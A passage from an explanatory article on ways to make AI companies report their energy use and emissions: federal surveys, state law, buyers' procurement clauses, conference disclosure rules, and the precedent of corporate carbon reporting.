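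The plan is also modelled on a monthly form that power plants send to the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency. Jhaveri and Palat propose a similar form for AI and suggest adding questions on data centres to existing federal surveys. Adding questions is probably the easier way to start because the agency already runs the surveys, but companies can still resist. In early 2024 the agency began an emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners' electricity use. An industry group and a mining company sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

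State law offers a partial alternative. California's SB 253, signed in 2023, called for companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to start reporting their emissions in 2026. Business groups challenged the law in court. The law applies to whole companies, so even full compliance wouldn't reveal the footprint of a particular model or of AI as a whole.

Federal reporting rules look unlikely for now. Trump supports rapid AI expansion and fossil fuels, and Boris Gamazaychikov of Sustainable AI Group told Axios that he didn't expect any regulation soon.

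### Buyers

Gamazaychikov thinks pressure from corporate customers, such as consumer brands, will do more for adoption than governments will. He has a commercial interest in this, because his firm advises companies on AI's environmental impact, but the reasoning is sound. A company that reports its supply-chain emissions has to count those from the AI services it buys, and it needs figures from the supplier to count them properly.

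Some customers have already funded their own research. Broadcasters and streaming companies, for example, paid for a 2026 report by the Carbon Trust, a climate consultancy, on AI video. Such research can help a whole industry make better estimates, but outside researchers still depend on what AI providers choose to release.

A contract can require more. If the invented agency rented its chatbot instead of running it, its tender could require each bidder to:

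- run 1,000 of the agency's own prompts and report the electricity used, with the equipment counted and the load
- report the same figures every month for the live service
- state the carbon intensity used, with its region and type
- let the agency publish the results after an agreed delay

The last condition is easy to forget, but without it the supplier could treat the figures as confidential, and every other buyer would have to negotiate for them separately.

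Procurement can fail when the buyer has little bargaining power. A small agency that demanded meter readings from OpenAI or Google would probably be offered only a standard contract and a published sustainability report. A national government or a group of large companies would have a much better chance of getting the readings, especially if they all used the same clause. The Antalya pledge invites governments to build their chosen commitments into public procurement. Jhaveri and Palat also want energy metrics in the sustainability rules for US federal agencies. The White House could add them without Congress, but the next administration could remove them just as easily.

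### Journals and conferences

A conference can reject a paper that lacks required information, so its organisers have more power over authors than the UN has over AI companies. Organisers have used this power cautiously. Since 2021, NeurIPS has required authors to complete a checklist that asks about computing resources, but they may answer "no" and explain why.

The results suggest that a checklist question alone isn't enough. Henderson and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS papers from before the checklist, and McGinness and colleagues surveyed papers from after it. The surveys counted different things, so they don't prove that the checklist had no effect, but they don't show a large improvement either.

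A stricter rule would require authors to report their energy use, but would accept a rough estimate if they have no meter. The main danger is that authors would enter careless figures just to complete the form, since reviewers rarely have time to check them. Organisers could catch the worst errors with software that compares the reported energy use with the hardware and running time.

Publication rules would improve data on research models and experiments, but a company that never submits a paper about its chatbot wouldn't have to report anything.

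### How corporate emissions reporting spread

Corporate emissions reporting was also voluntary at first. The GHG Protocol published its first standard for companies in 2001. A year later a new organisation, the Carbon Disclosure Project, sent a questionnaire to 500 of the world's largest companies on behalf of institutional investors. It repeated the survey regularly, so companies that didn't answer became easy to identify. In 2013 the United Kingdom began requiring emissions figures in the annual reports of its quoted companies.

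It therefore took 12 years to get from a common method to a legal duty in one large economy. The method led to that duty partly because investors could ask every company the same questions and many companies already had the data and staff to comply by the time the British government acted.

Reporting is common in the digital sector but still incomplete more than two decades after the first standard. IT-Online reports that 163 of 200 digital companies disclosed their electricity use for 2024, which totaled 494 terawatt-hours.

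On the same timetable, a duty based on ITU's 2026 guidelines would arrive in 2038, which is far too late for a technology that changes every few months. AI companies could move faster because most already have meters, accountants and a yearly reporting cycle. They also have several methods to choose from, but AI has no equivalent of the investors' questionnaire.

Shareholders are well placed to start a questionnaire. Some Amazon investors are already worried about the environmental impact of data centres and the opposition to them, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants*. The questionnaire could go to just a few companies at first, because ten companies used 54% of the electricity in IT-Online's total.
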